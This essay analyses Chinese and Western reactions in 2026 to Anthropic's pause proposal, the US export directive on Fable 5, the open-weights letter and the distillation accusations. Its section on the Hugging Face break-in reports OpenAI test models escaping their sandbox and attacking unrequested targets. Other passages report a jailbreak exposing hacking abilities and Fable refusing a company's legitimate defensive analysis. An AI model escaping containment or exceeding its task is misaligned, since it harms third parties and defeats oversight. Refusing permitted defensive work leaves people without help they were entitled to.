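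The remarks by Marcus and LeCun that the centre cites offer no evidence that Anthropic wanted to hurt its rivals. If they are right, the company exaggerated the danger, but it could have done so sincerely. Marcus had questioned its motives elsewhere. On X he called the proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric — perfectly timed for the IPO", a line that Outlook Business also reported. The centre argues at length that the share listing helps explain the proposal, so it is odd that it left out this remark from a well-known critic.

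It did the same with Enderle, who told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic was "hyping its capabilities to investors", although he thought its productivity figures were probably genuine. The centre quotes him only on feasibility. On motive, Mueller only asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the status quo to catch up or to keep its lead. The centre omits his remarks that AI "definitely needs some level of regulation" and that sooner was better. Murdoch's point, which the centre takes from the *Guardian*, concerns what Anthropic counts as safety, not the pause.

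Two economists in the Business Insider article would have been better sources for the centre. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics argued that open-weight models are the main threat to frontier labs' profits, and that frightened governments would naturally ban them. Francesco Bianchi of Johns Hopkins University wrote that the risk "might be real" but that it was very convenient for a market leader to ask for a freeze. Bianchi treated the danger and the company's commercial interest as separate questions, which the centre often does not do.

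The same article quoted the political economist Andrew Hall, who was sceptical about how a pause would work but thought the idea no longer seemed so far-fetched. The centre describes a cool reception and quotes no supporter of the proposal. It also quotes no Chinese scientist, although Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had backed binding test thresholds in April.

### The share listing and the cost of tests

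The centre's own arguments begin with the timing of the pause report. On 1 June, Anthropic confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing, a week after a $65 billion funding round that valued it at $965 billion. It published the report three days after the filing. The centre argues that a reputation for safety adds to Anthropic's valuation, and that data meant to show danger also show investors how advanced the company's models are.

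The point about the data is hard to dispute, because publishing a 52-fold speedup also advertises it. The dates are weaker evidence, because Anthropic issues warnings so often that one will fall close to almost any date that matters to its investors. By the centre's own account, Anthropic released a report on the misuse of its models in August 2025 and withheld Mythos Preview from the public as too dangerous in April 2026, and Clark forecast self-improvement in early May.

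The centre also finds it suspicious that Amodei's name is missing from the 2023 pause letter. But the proposed pause would have affected OpenAI first, so a company that cared only about slowing its rivals had a good reason to support it. ControlAI has stronger evidence that Amodei changed his mind. It says that two years before the June report, he called pausing AI development the "most extreme" version of an "extreme position". He may have changed his view because of the technology or because of Anthropic's lead.

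The centre could have made more of Anthropic's decision in February 2026, reported by Nolan, to drop its promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone". In June, Favaro and Clark gave much the same reason for not pausing alone. They wrote only that they "expect" the company would slow down if others verifiably did, and the centre is right that this is not a commitment.

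Anthropic already pays for adversarial testing, in which staff try to make a model misbehave, and for internal reviews under its safety policy. In its 15 June analysis, the Fudan University centre therefore expects a compulsory testing law to cost the company little but to place heavy burdens on small start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers. The centre is repeating the fixed-cost argument, but adds that Anthropic has already absorbed much of the cost.

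Anthropic released a legislative proposal along with Amodei's essay, and its thresholds undermine the centre's argument about small developers. According to a summary by BestHub, the tests would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations whose developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 1047, but a university laboratory or a start-up with a $50 million budget would be exempt whatever it trained. The centre's list of sources for this analysis contains only the essay and Anthropic's statement on the June directive, so the centre may not have consulted the proposal.

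As with SB 53, the argument about absorbed costs still applies to large competitors that have done less testing. That complaint is narrower than the centre's and less sympathetic, since the companies harmed would be among the richest in the world.

### Red lines, the Pentagon and the NSA

The centre's most original criticism is that Anthropic's idea of safety stops at the American border. Anthropic bars military customers from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The centre argues that both restrictions mainly protect the American public, and that a universal principle of safety would also cover military and intelligence operations abroad.

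This criticism is right about surveillance, because a rule that protects only Americans from mass surveillance leaves everyone else exposed. It is less convincing about weapons, because the red line in Anthropic's contract, as the centre itself describes it, has no geographical limit. The limit appears in the law proposed in Amodei's essay, which would "ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons", so the contract was stricter than the proposed law. Still, a Chinese reader could reasonably ask why Amodei, if he was worried about humanity, wanted a legal ban that covered only his own country.

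The weapons clause cost Anthropic government business. It had won a Defense Department contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first frontier model on American classified networks. When the contract came up for renewal, the department wanted the restrictions removed and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 the president directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, saying these measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. In June, The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control* reported signs that the dispute was easing in parts of the government.

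The centre treats the military contract as evidence of Anthropic's ties to the American state, and the refusal that endangered those ties as a "core element" of the company's safety branding. Both could be true, since a company can improve its reputation by taking a stand at a loss. But if cooperation and refusal both count as evidence of self-interest, it is hard to see what Anthropic could have done that would count against the theory. The size of the loss is some evidence that the company meant what it said.

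The centre has a stronger case when it turns to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. It cites an Axios report that the NSA kept using Mythos despite the designation, and a *Financial Times* report of 5 June that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the agency use the model and design offensive cyber operations. A company that helps to plan cyberattacks while warning about AI-enabled ones can expect to be called inconsistent. Anthropic might answer that it wants democracies to have these capabilities first, as Amodei has argued since at least January 2025, but to a Chinese reader that answer would confirm the complaint.

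However, these facts show that the American state uses Anthropic's products. To support a hegemony reading, they would also have to show that the state uses the company's warnings. Anthropic was also not unusual in working for the military. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on classified networks. The centre mentions these agreements only as a reason why outsiders would struggle to verify a pause.

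American academics were already worried about these ties. On 7 June the Internet Governance Project (2026), which had criticized OpenAI's warnings about China the year before, described a growing connection between frontier developers, geopolitical competition and American security agencies. Its concern did not depend on a theory about Anthropic's share price.

### The directive of 12 June

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The order required it to cut off access to the models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied.

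Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reported that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes. Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could expose Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the same capability. The centre noticed that this was awkward for Anthropic, which had spent the month describing the dangers of frontier AI and now had to argue that its own model was less dangerous than the government thought.

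The centre's 15 June analysis argues that Anthropic tried to work with the American government and failed. This would explain the government's order against Anthropic, which seems to contradict the view that the two are working together. The analysis reads Amodei's essay as an attempt to repair relations after the quarrel with the Pentagon. In this reading, the domestic limit on the weapons ban suited the administration's "America First" agenda, and the coalition of democracies and tighter chip controls suited its rivalry with China. The centre takes the order as evidence that a company that ties itself to national strategy can be subjected to the same state power it hoped to benefit from.

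That story is coherent, and attempts at capture do fail. But Amodei had called for tighter chip controls more than a year before the Pentagon dispute, so he can't have adopted that position to repair the damage. The essay also called for compulsory tests, although the centre itself says the administration preferred voluntary ones. That contradicted an executive order the president had issued eight days earlier, so it was unlikely to win his favour.

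The sequence of events does not support the centre's explanation of the directive either. According to Axios, the directive followed a warning from Amazon about a particular security flaw. The centre ends its 17 June analysis by suggesting, without evidence and apparently as a joke, that President Trump and his commerce secretary had read the pause report closely and decided to act before it was too late to intervene.

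The two analyses therefore mainly offer a capture reading. The centre warns that corporate calls for a pause could become tools of competition between states, which points towards a hegemony reading. But in its account Anthropic courts Washington, which acts as it chooses. The 15 June text also concedes that safety claims and commercial interests can reinforce each other, which is milder than She Zongming's column and much milder than Sacks. Amodei's September essay, which did call for slower development, would have suited the centre's argument better than the June report.

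The government lifted its controls on Mythos on 26 June and on Fable four days later. In *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) wrote that the United States was in effect licensing frontier models while denying it, under rules that officials seemed to be making up as they went along. Amodei had asked for the government to be able to block models, but based on independent tests. Kahn thought the lasting damage was to trust, because foreign customers had learned that Washington could switch off an American model overnight. He wrote that more businesses were now talking about open models, the most capable of which came from China.

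## July and August 2026: The open-weights letter and China's open-model strategy

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download and that rivalled the best American ones. It gave another option to the businesses that had begun looking at open models after the Fable shutdown. According to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and keep America's lead.

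American companies objected quickly. On 22 July more than 200 start-ups wrote to the administration, arguing that restrictions could weaken them and give the AI giants a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies and organisations published the open letter that prompted She Zongming's column.

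### What the letter asked for

Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), never mentions China. The signatories compare open-weight models to open-source software, which most of the internet runs on. They argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They ask policymakers for more computing power for start-ups and researchers and for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and ask them to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

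The signatories also argue on safety grounds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They say defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that many researchers looking at an open model will find more flaws than one company's staff. But they acknowledge that a developer loses control of the weights on release, and that modified copies are hard to trace.

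The letter's purpose, stated in its title and repeated in its last sentence, is for the United States to lead in building this future. The first 25 signatories included Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Andreessen Horowitz and the defence contractor Palantir. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Black Forest Labs also signed, so companies could evidently support the letter without caring much about American leadership.

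OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the letter at first. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that these leaders in closed models would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI had backed the letter by 26 July, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026), and Google signed too. By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the page that hosts the letter, listed more than 270 signatories, including the Chinese computer maker Lenovo but not Anthropic.

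OpenAI and Google have much the same commercial reason as Anthropic to dislike open models, so a company's signature is weak evidence of its interests. She Zongming cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were both lobbying privately for restrictions on Chinese open models. If that is right, OpenAI gave up very little by signing. Forlini distrusted the signatories' motives as well. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and the software company Replit builds its product on other companies' models and wants them cheap. OpenAI may have feared a government that decides which models a company can offer.

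### Amodei's reply

In his statement of 27 July, published by Anthropic, Amodei denied that the company had ever sought a ban. He also called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would be protectionist.

His reasoning starts from two dangers. The greater one, in his view, is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds more powerful models than America's and uses them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are open, since the most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret for the Chinese army. The other danger is that someone uses a powerful model for a cyberattack or biological attack. Open models from any country may increase this risk, but banning American companies from using them would not stop criminals.

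He therefore asked for an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on smuggling and distillation, and mandatory safety tests for capable models, open or closed. He thought the tests would have to be global to work, and that Beijing might agree to them because biological weapons threaten China too.

The measures on chips and distillation could hurt Chinese open models more than the ban Amodei rejected. Under a ban, Moonshot would lose its American business users, but with fewer chips and fewer of Claude's answers to train on, it would have a weaker model to release anywhere. Critics who suspected that Amodei wanted less competition from China were right about the measures' likely effect, but they had much less evidence that his motive was commercial.

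The London law firm Mishcon de Reya made a more precise criticism in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It noted that Anthropic sells its models to the American government and defence customers, so Anthropic's objection is to powerful AI in the wrong state's hands. The firm thought this might be correct as American policy, "but it is not a safety argument". It viewed the proposed tests more favourably, arguing that exempting small developers from them is the right answer to the charge of regulatory capture, provided that AI labs don't set the threshold alone.

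### Two columns on 29 July

Besides Sacks, Gurley and Ng, She Zongming cites Kai-Fu Lee (李开复), founder of 01.AI, a Chinese competitor of Anthropic. Lee said that those who had not signed the letter deserved more attention than those who had, and attached a picture of Claude. Peter Steinberger, an employee of OpenAI, another competitor, said he was proud that his company had signed while Anthropic stayed silent.

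The columnist, She Zongming, quotes an Anthropic researcher, Julian Schrittwieser, who joked that he looked forward to Nvidia opening the source code of CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. She Zongming replies that supporting open source doesn't oblige a company to give everything away, and that Anthropic has every right to keep its own models closed, but objects to Anthropic asking the government to restrict other people's models. The columnist also quotes Amodei's denial but argues that his three requests together would amount to a Huawei ban for AI. That reasonably describes the measures on chips and distillation, but the tests would also apply to Claude.

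She Zongming also writes in the column that anyone who has lived through "非必要不××" ("unless necessary, do not …") should scoff at Amodei's logic, because safety should not be a reason to shut things down. The phrase apparently alludes to China's pandemic-control slogans against unnecessary outings and travel. A Chinese reader might therefore distrust an appeal to safety without knowing George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture.

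The evidence for calling Anthropic a "regulation catcher" is weaker. The column reports that the company spent 330% more on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This shows that Anthropic was trying harder to influence officials, but not that it succeeded or that the public was worse off as a result. In June, Ng had complained more concretely that Anthropic had barred developers from using Fable 5 to build competing language models, and had at first secretly weakened its answers to users it detected doing such research. After a backlash, Anthropic disclosed when it did this but kept the restriction. Ng concluded that the company had used safety arguments to hinder potential competitors. This was not regulatory capture, because no regulator was involved, but it is relevant to Anthropic's motives.

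The other column, Li Yang's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), appeared in the state-run newspaper China Daily. Li offers a capture reading, arguing that Amodei's security rhetoric hides a wish to protect "a closed-source monopoly business model". Li attributes Amodei's proposals to Anthropic's fear of losing customers, although the column opens by saying that the AI race is now about who writes the rules, which sounds like the start of an argument about discourse power.

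Li's own evidence contradicts the word "monopoly". Li reports that Chinese models account for more than half of the tokens that American companies use through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. The figure excludes what companies buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, but it still shows too much competition for a monopoly.

Li also misreports Amodei in two places. Li says Amodei argues that open-weight models, "particularly Chinese ones", present exceptional risks, but Amodei wrote that it does not matter whether they come from China or anywhere else. Li also says Amodei believes open models let China get around chip restrictions, but Amodei said this about distillation. Both changes make Amodei's position look like simple hostility to Chinese open models.

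Another, more recent omission is the 28 July appeal in which more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to escape human control, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Many of them presumably own shares in their employers, but one company's concern about open models doesn't explain why employees of several labs signed the appeal.

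The two columns describe the letter's purpose differently. She Zongming's column gives the letter's full title, which includes the words "American AI leadership", and quotes its sentence about what that leadership depends on, though it credits the sentence to Jensen Huang. It also suggests that Silicon Valley embraced open models partly because closed ones could no longer guarantee an American advantage. Li's column in China Daily says only that the companies urged support for open models and resistance to "premature" regulation. It doesn't mention that Nvidia and its allies were offering Washington a way to stay ahead.

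### The distillation dispute

Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic objects to how Chinese labs got Claude's answers. It does not sell Claude in China, and its 2025 ownership rule also excluded Chinese-owned subsidiaries, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that ran networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time. The labs asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, or to grade answers so they could train on the grades.

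Anthropic said it identified the labs from internet addresses, shared infrastructure and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It made its first accusation in February 2026. In June it wrote to two senators about Alibaba, according to The Standard. Its September report named seven Chinese labs, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gave further figures.

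| Date of the accusation | Lab | Period covered | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Not given | Over 16 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12 million |

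The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the figures can't be added. DeepSeek, the most famous of the companies, accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges in February. In September Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their customers' questions to Claude and presenting its answers as their own. If this is true, the victims include Chinese users who did not know their data was going to an American company.

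Chinese officials denied the general charge. After the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. TechRadar quoted the embassy's statement that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. Neither remark addresses the accounts or the numbers. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June or September. She Zongming writes that the three companies accused in February did not rebut the charge.

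The counts come from Anthropic's own records, and it is unclear whether anyone independent has checked them. A check would help explain the Alibaba figures. In June Anthropic reported almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, but in September it attributed more than five times as many exchanges to just over 3,500 accounts. Anthropic may have grouped the accounts differently, but only someone with access to its logs could confirm this.

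Other accusers make the basic story more believable. Google and OpenAI complained of similar campaigns in February, according to Lawfare. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that on 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six named Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. None of these accusers is neutral, and the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector as a whole owes to distillation. Anthropic had claimed in February that Chinese labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and that claim needs much more evidence than a count of exchanges.

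Li, writing before the advisory, argues that everyone distils and that Washington has published no evidence of Chinese companies illegally extracting model weights or data. The first point is true but doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. The second partly answers an accusation Anthropic had not made, because distillation copies a model's behaviour without taking its weights. The open letter that Li cites approvingly is more careful, as its signatories defend distillation as a technique but call unlawful extraction from closed models a legitimate concern that needs targeted legal and commercial remedies. Amodei said he agreed on this point.

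Responding to the February accusation, Elon Musk said the Chinese labs had dared to steal what Anthropic had stolen from human programmers, a line She Zongming quotes with relish. Mishcon de Reya also thought that an industry facing lawsuits over allegedly pirated books needed to explain its own conduct. This makes Anthropic a less sympathetic victim, but it doesn't affect whether the Chinese labs did what the company says they did.

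### Why China favours open models

Open source was Chinese policy well before DeepSeek became famous. The 14th Five-Year Plan, adopted in 2021, promised support for open-source communities and encouraged companies to open their software code. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI through the economy, called for open-source projects with international influence and encouraged universities to give students credit for open-source work. These documents encourage openness but don't require companies to publish their best models.

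Chinese companies have their own reasons to do so. A little-known developer in Beijing or Hangzhou will struggle to sell foreigners access to a model on its own servers, particularly when foreign governments are warning about Chinese apps. Open weights avoid the privacy problem with those apps because users can run the model on their own servers, and the weights are free to download. The downloads counted in the Stanford study *Beyond DeepSeek* bring in no money by themselves, but they give a company a reputation and a community of developers who know its products. Replit's head of AI, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", and that Kimi K3 had done very well at design in Replit's early tests.

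The shortage of chips also gives Chinese companies a reason to release their models' weights. By July 2026 Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, with a 25% surcharge, but still blocked Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to Hindustan Times. A company that sells access to a model needs many chips to run it for customers. If it releases the weights, customers supply the chips themselves. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) says it trained its open model GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. If so, export controls haven't prevented Chinese companies from training strong models, though this doesn't refute Amodei's narrower claim that China can't surpass America without American chips.

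Open models are also useful in diplomacy. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model with few conditions. Hindustan Times saw the release as a way for China to present itself as a reliable alternative to increasingly closed American labs. The June directive on Fable and Mythos had strengthened that case. Kahn saw businesses taking more interest in open models, and Ng wrote that governments, including American allies, now had a stronger reason to invest in them.

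Western advocates of open models and Chinese officials therefore both oppose broad restrictions and say that more countries and companies should have access to advanced AI. Fortune (2026) noted that Xi Jinping was arguing for openness "from a rival capital", making the same case as Huang's letter, and that Huang had praised Chinese open models as excellent.

They disagree about who should benefit. Huang's co-signatories want the world to build on American models, while the State Council wants Chinese projects to have that influence. Ng wants no single country to have it. In his June letter he compared American limits on chips to Chinese threats to withhold rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need, and argued that each had pushed the other side to find alternatives. A Chinese writer can easily borrow his defence of open models, but his objection to governments using supplies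 as leverage also applies to Beijing.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Both columnists used an incident that began at OpenAI to argue for open models. In July the company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The models escaped from their isolated test environment through a flaw in the software that supplied it with code packages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI did not identify the problem for around ten days, and Hugging Face had contained the intrusion before anyone knew which models were responsible.

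Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5. Hugging Face's head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC that this failed because the model's guardrails could not detect that the company was defending itself. The company then used GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a copy of the CNBC report.

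Li uses the episode to argue that transparency can strengthen security as much as secrecy can. Li gets the basic facts right but says the OpenAI model breached internal safeguards without mentioning that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed some of them. Li also credits GLM-5.2's success to transparency, while Jernite's account suggests the simpler explanation that the model did not refuse. A closed model that recognised verified defenders would have helped too, and Mishcon de Reya similarly recommends wider access for professionals who can be held accountable.

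The incident does weaken the idea that closed models are safe because their developers control them, but it also weakens the case for releasing the weights of a model that can do this. OpenAI had to reduce the refusals itself, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards and run it where no company can watch. Amodei bases his reply on a point the London statement made in April, that nobody can recall released weights. Mishcon de Reya adds that nobody can limit how often a model runs on someone else's hardware or restore safeguards that a user has removed.

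The signatories answer that defenders gain as much as attackers. This is most plausible for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it quickly. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Open weights also give outsiders less insight than the comparison with open-source software implies. Hindustan Times explained that people can read source code line by line, but a downloaded model is still largely a black box, and its developer may not publish the training data or the method.

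A danger discovered after release is much harder to deal with in an open model. In June, Anthropic could disable Fable within hours of an order from Washington, but Moonshot could not do the same for copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded. None of this shows that Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 is too dangerous to release. Mishcon de Reya, citing work by the UK AI Security Institute, argues that the case for restriction depends on how close a model is to the frontier in dangerous capabilities, and becomes much stronger once models consistently outperform human experts at hacking.

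For customers outside the United States, that is a reason to prefer Kimi K3, because a company that can recall a dangerous model can also cut off their access to a harmless one. Testing models before release would avoid part of this conflict, since it could identify a dangerous model while its developer still controlled it, without giving anyone the power to cut off access later.

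## September to December 2026: State media and the charge of American hegemony

In July 2026, Chinese columnists who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business mostly inferred this from the company's interests. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay in which he called on the whole industry to slow down and wrote that his proposed measures against China would widen America's lead. Chinese state media could now quote him instead of inferring a motive from his financial interests.

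### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer by helping to build the next generation of models, and in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

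The Fudan University centre had found it suspicious that Amodei did not sign the 2023 pause letter. He now said that a pause made little sense at the time, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from models that weak. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

By "pacing" he means taking enough time to make models safe, and letting outsiders confirm it, without halting training. He proposes three steps:

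1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the sort of access its own employees have, so that they can watch how it trains models as well as test the results. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, since an agreement between competitors to slow down may break antitrust law.
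3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column, describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Amodei wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He repeated his July requests on chip sales, smuggling and distillation. Global Times quotes the sentence that caused the most trouble, his prediction that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

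A critic who argues that Anthropic wants safety rules for the sake of its stock-market listing has to guess at its executives' motives, but in this sentence Amodei himself states the effect he expects on the balance between two countries and recommends the measures that would produce it. Even a reader who thinks he is entirely sincere has to accept the sentence as evidence that he wants America to stay ahead. Elsewhere in the essay he says that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and the mention of commercial advantage gives some support to the capture reading too.

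However, the sentence is about chips and distillation, and it gives no reason to think that the evaluators or the speed limits are a pretext. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025, when it was not asking anyone to slow down, that it wanted to widen the American lead, so its wish for a lead doesn't depend on the proposal to slow down.

Amodei also has a reason for wanting both. A leader who slows down for safety work may lose to a runner-up who doesn't, so the leader will want a bigger lead first. The New Indian Express column applies a game-theory model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to this problem. In the model, such a race ends when the trailing country comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The columnist counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. A Chinese critic could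 therefore accept that Amodei is sincere and still think he had chosen the wrong way to get China to slow down.

### The witnesses in Global Times

Global Times, a nationalist tabloid published by *People's Daily*, ran its English report on 13 September. Xiang Ligang (项立刚), who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called Amodei's rhetoric hostile and groundless. He also pointed to the tension in the essay between admitting that global pacing needs China's cooperation and proposing to hold China back.

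The other two experts talked more about business. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robots and other embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen and used to work with Amodei, said that technology companies gain in the short term by making AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Once people believe that AI will decide national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Officials then give it more attention, competitors find it harder to enter the industry, and investors value it more highly. This is more interesting than most regulatory-capture arguments because some of these benefits arrive even if no law passes.

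Xiao Qian, vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan leads, said that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models to protect Anthropic from cheaper open models. Neither Xiao nor Liu offers evidence of Amodei's motives, although Liu, who worked with him, might have had some.

Liu also warned that long-term risks should be taken seriously, and said that humans must keep ultimate control whoever develops AI. The newspaper puts the warning at the end of a sentence about geopolitics and valuations, where a reader could easily miss it, but ends the article with Liu's remark about human control.

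Global Times then says that Amodei's claims had drawn scepticism from "some Western media", but its own quotations don't support this. The BBC attributed the view that the essay was "less about safety than about consolidating control over AI technology" to "some observers". Global Times writes that The Atlantic "raised similar questions", but the magazine was describing how other people would respond. Some would dismiss the essay as "po-faced posturing", sceptics would see a marketing pitch, and accelerationists would see established companies keeping others out. A journalist can describe such doubts before agreeing with them or answering them, so the quotations don't show what either outlet thought of Amodei.

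The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, speaking for himself, wrote that Amodei had made the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. The report doesn't mention that Amodei had denied in July that he wanted to ban open models. Palihapitiya co-hosts the podcast *All-In* with David Sacks, so the two are not wholly independent sources.

### The commentary and the ministries

The Chinese-language *Global Times* published a harsher commentary the same day. *Beijing Daily* had reposted it by 5:36 that afternoon, under a headline accusing America's "tech right" (科技右翼) of serving up a Cold War script. According to the Hong Kong site HK01, *Global Times* accepted that rapid progress in AI had brought real dangers, including loss of control, and called them a problem for all humanity. It also accused Amodei of trying to contain China through technical barriers and a "rule monopoly"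 (规则垄断), preserve Washington's hegemony in advanced technology, and shut China out of global AI governance.

The Chinese phrase 规则垄断 means a monopoly over rules. In the commentary, the complaint is that Washington would write the rules for everyone, which is much closer to discourse power than to Stigler's work on regulatory capture. The English version, quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, sounds like the capture critique because it translates the phrase as "regulatory monopolies".

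The charge that Amodei wants to exclude China from AI governance is hard to reconcile with his third step, an attempt to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. The newspaper can reply that he wants to negotiate only after weakening China, although he wrote that the steps need not come strictly in order. Its best argument is that China supplies so much of the world's AI that cutting it off would increase the risk of losing control of AI, and that a slowdown without China would be pointless. Amodei partly agrees, since he also says that global pacing needs China.

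Officials were more restrained about the essay. On 14 September, a Reuters reporter asked Guo Jiakun (郭嘉昆), a foreign ministry spokesman, about the calls to slow down and the claim that a Chinese lead might threaten security. According to United Daily News in Taiwan, Guo answered that spreading "threat narratives" and competing maliciously would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody. In the reported answer, he did not accuse any company of seeking profit or mention hegemony.

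The commerce ministry did use the word "hegemony", but three days before the essay appeared. On 9 September, the day after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, a ministry spokesperson called such accusations baseless and "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The spokesperson also accused Washington of trying to monopolise computing power. These remarks were about the distillation dispute, not Amodei's proposal to slow down.

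Global Times got the order of events right, but some Western writers did not. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), published by The Next Web, reported that the ministry was talking about the essay, though its words came from an earlier quarrel. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter post by Alberto, attributed Global Times's phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping. Readers of either would think that the Chinese leadership had condemned the essay in those terms.

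### Hu Xijin's cage

Hu Xijin (胡锡进), a former editor of *Global Times* who now writes as an individual commentator, took the danger more seriously than his old newspaper did. In *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (13 September 2026), he told readers that recursive self-improvement was already getting out of control and that AI was showing signs of betraying humanity. Amodei had written only that self-improvement was starting to happen and could outpace people's ability to control it. Hu made the warning more alarming, which is unusual among Amodei's Chinese critics.

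Hu blamed the problem on the way America develops AI. He compared American AI to an oversized brain with a feeble body, short of electricity, factories and useful work, and likely to make trouble out of boredom. He argued that Chinese AI develops inside an economy that gives it plenty to do. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on a task, so idleness doesn't explain the one incident he discusses.

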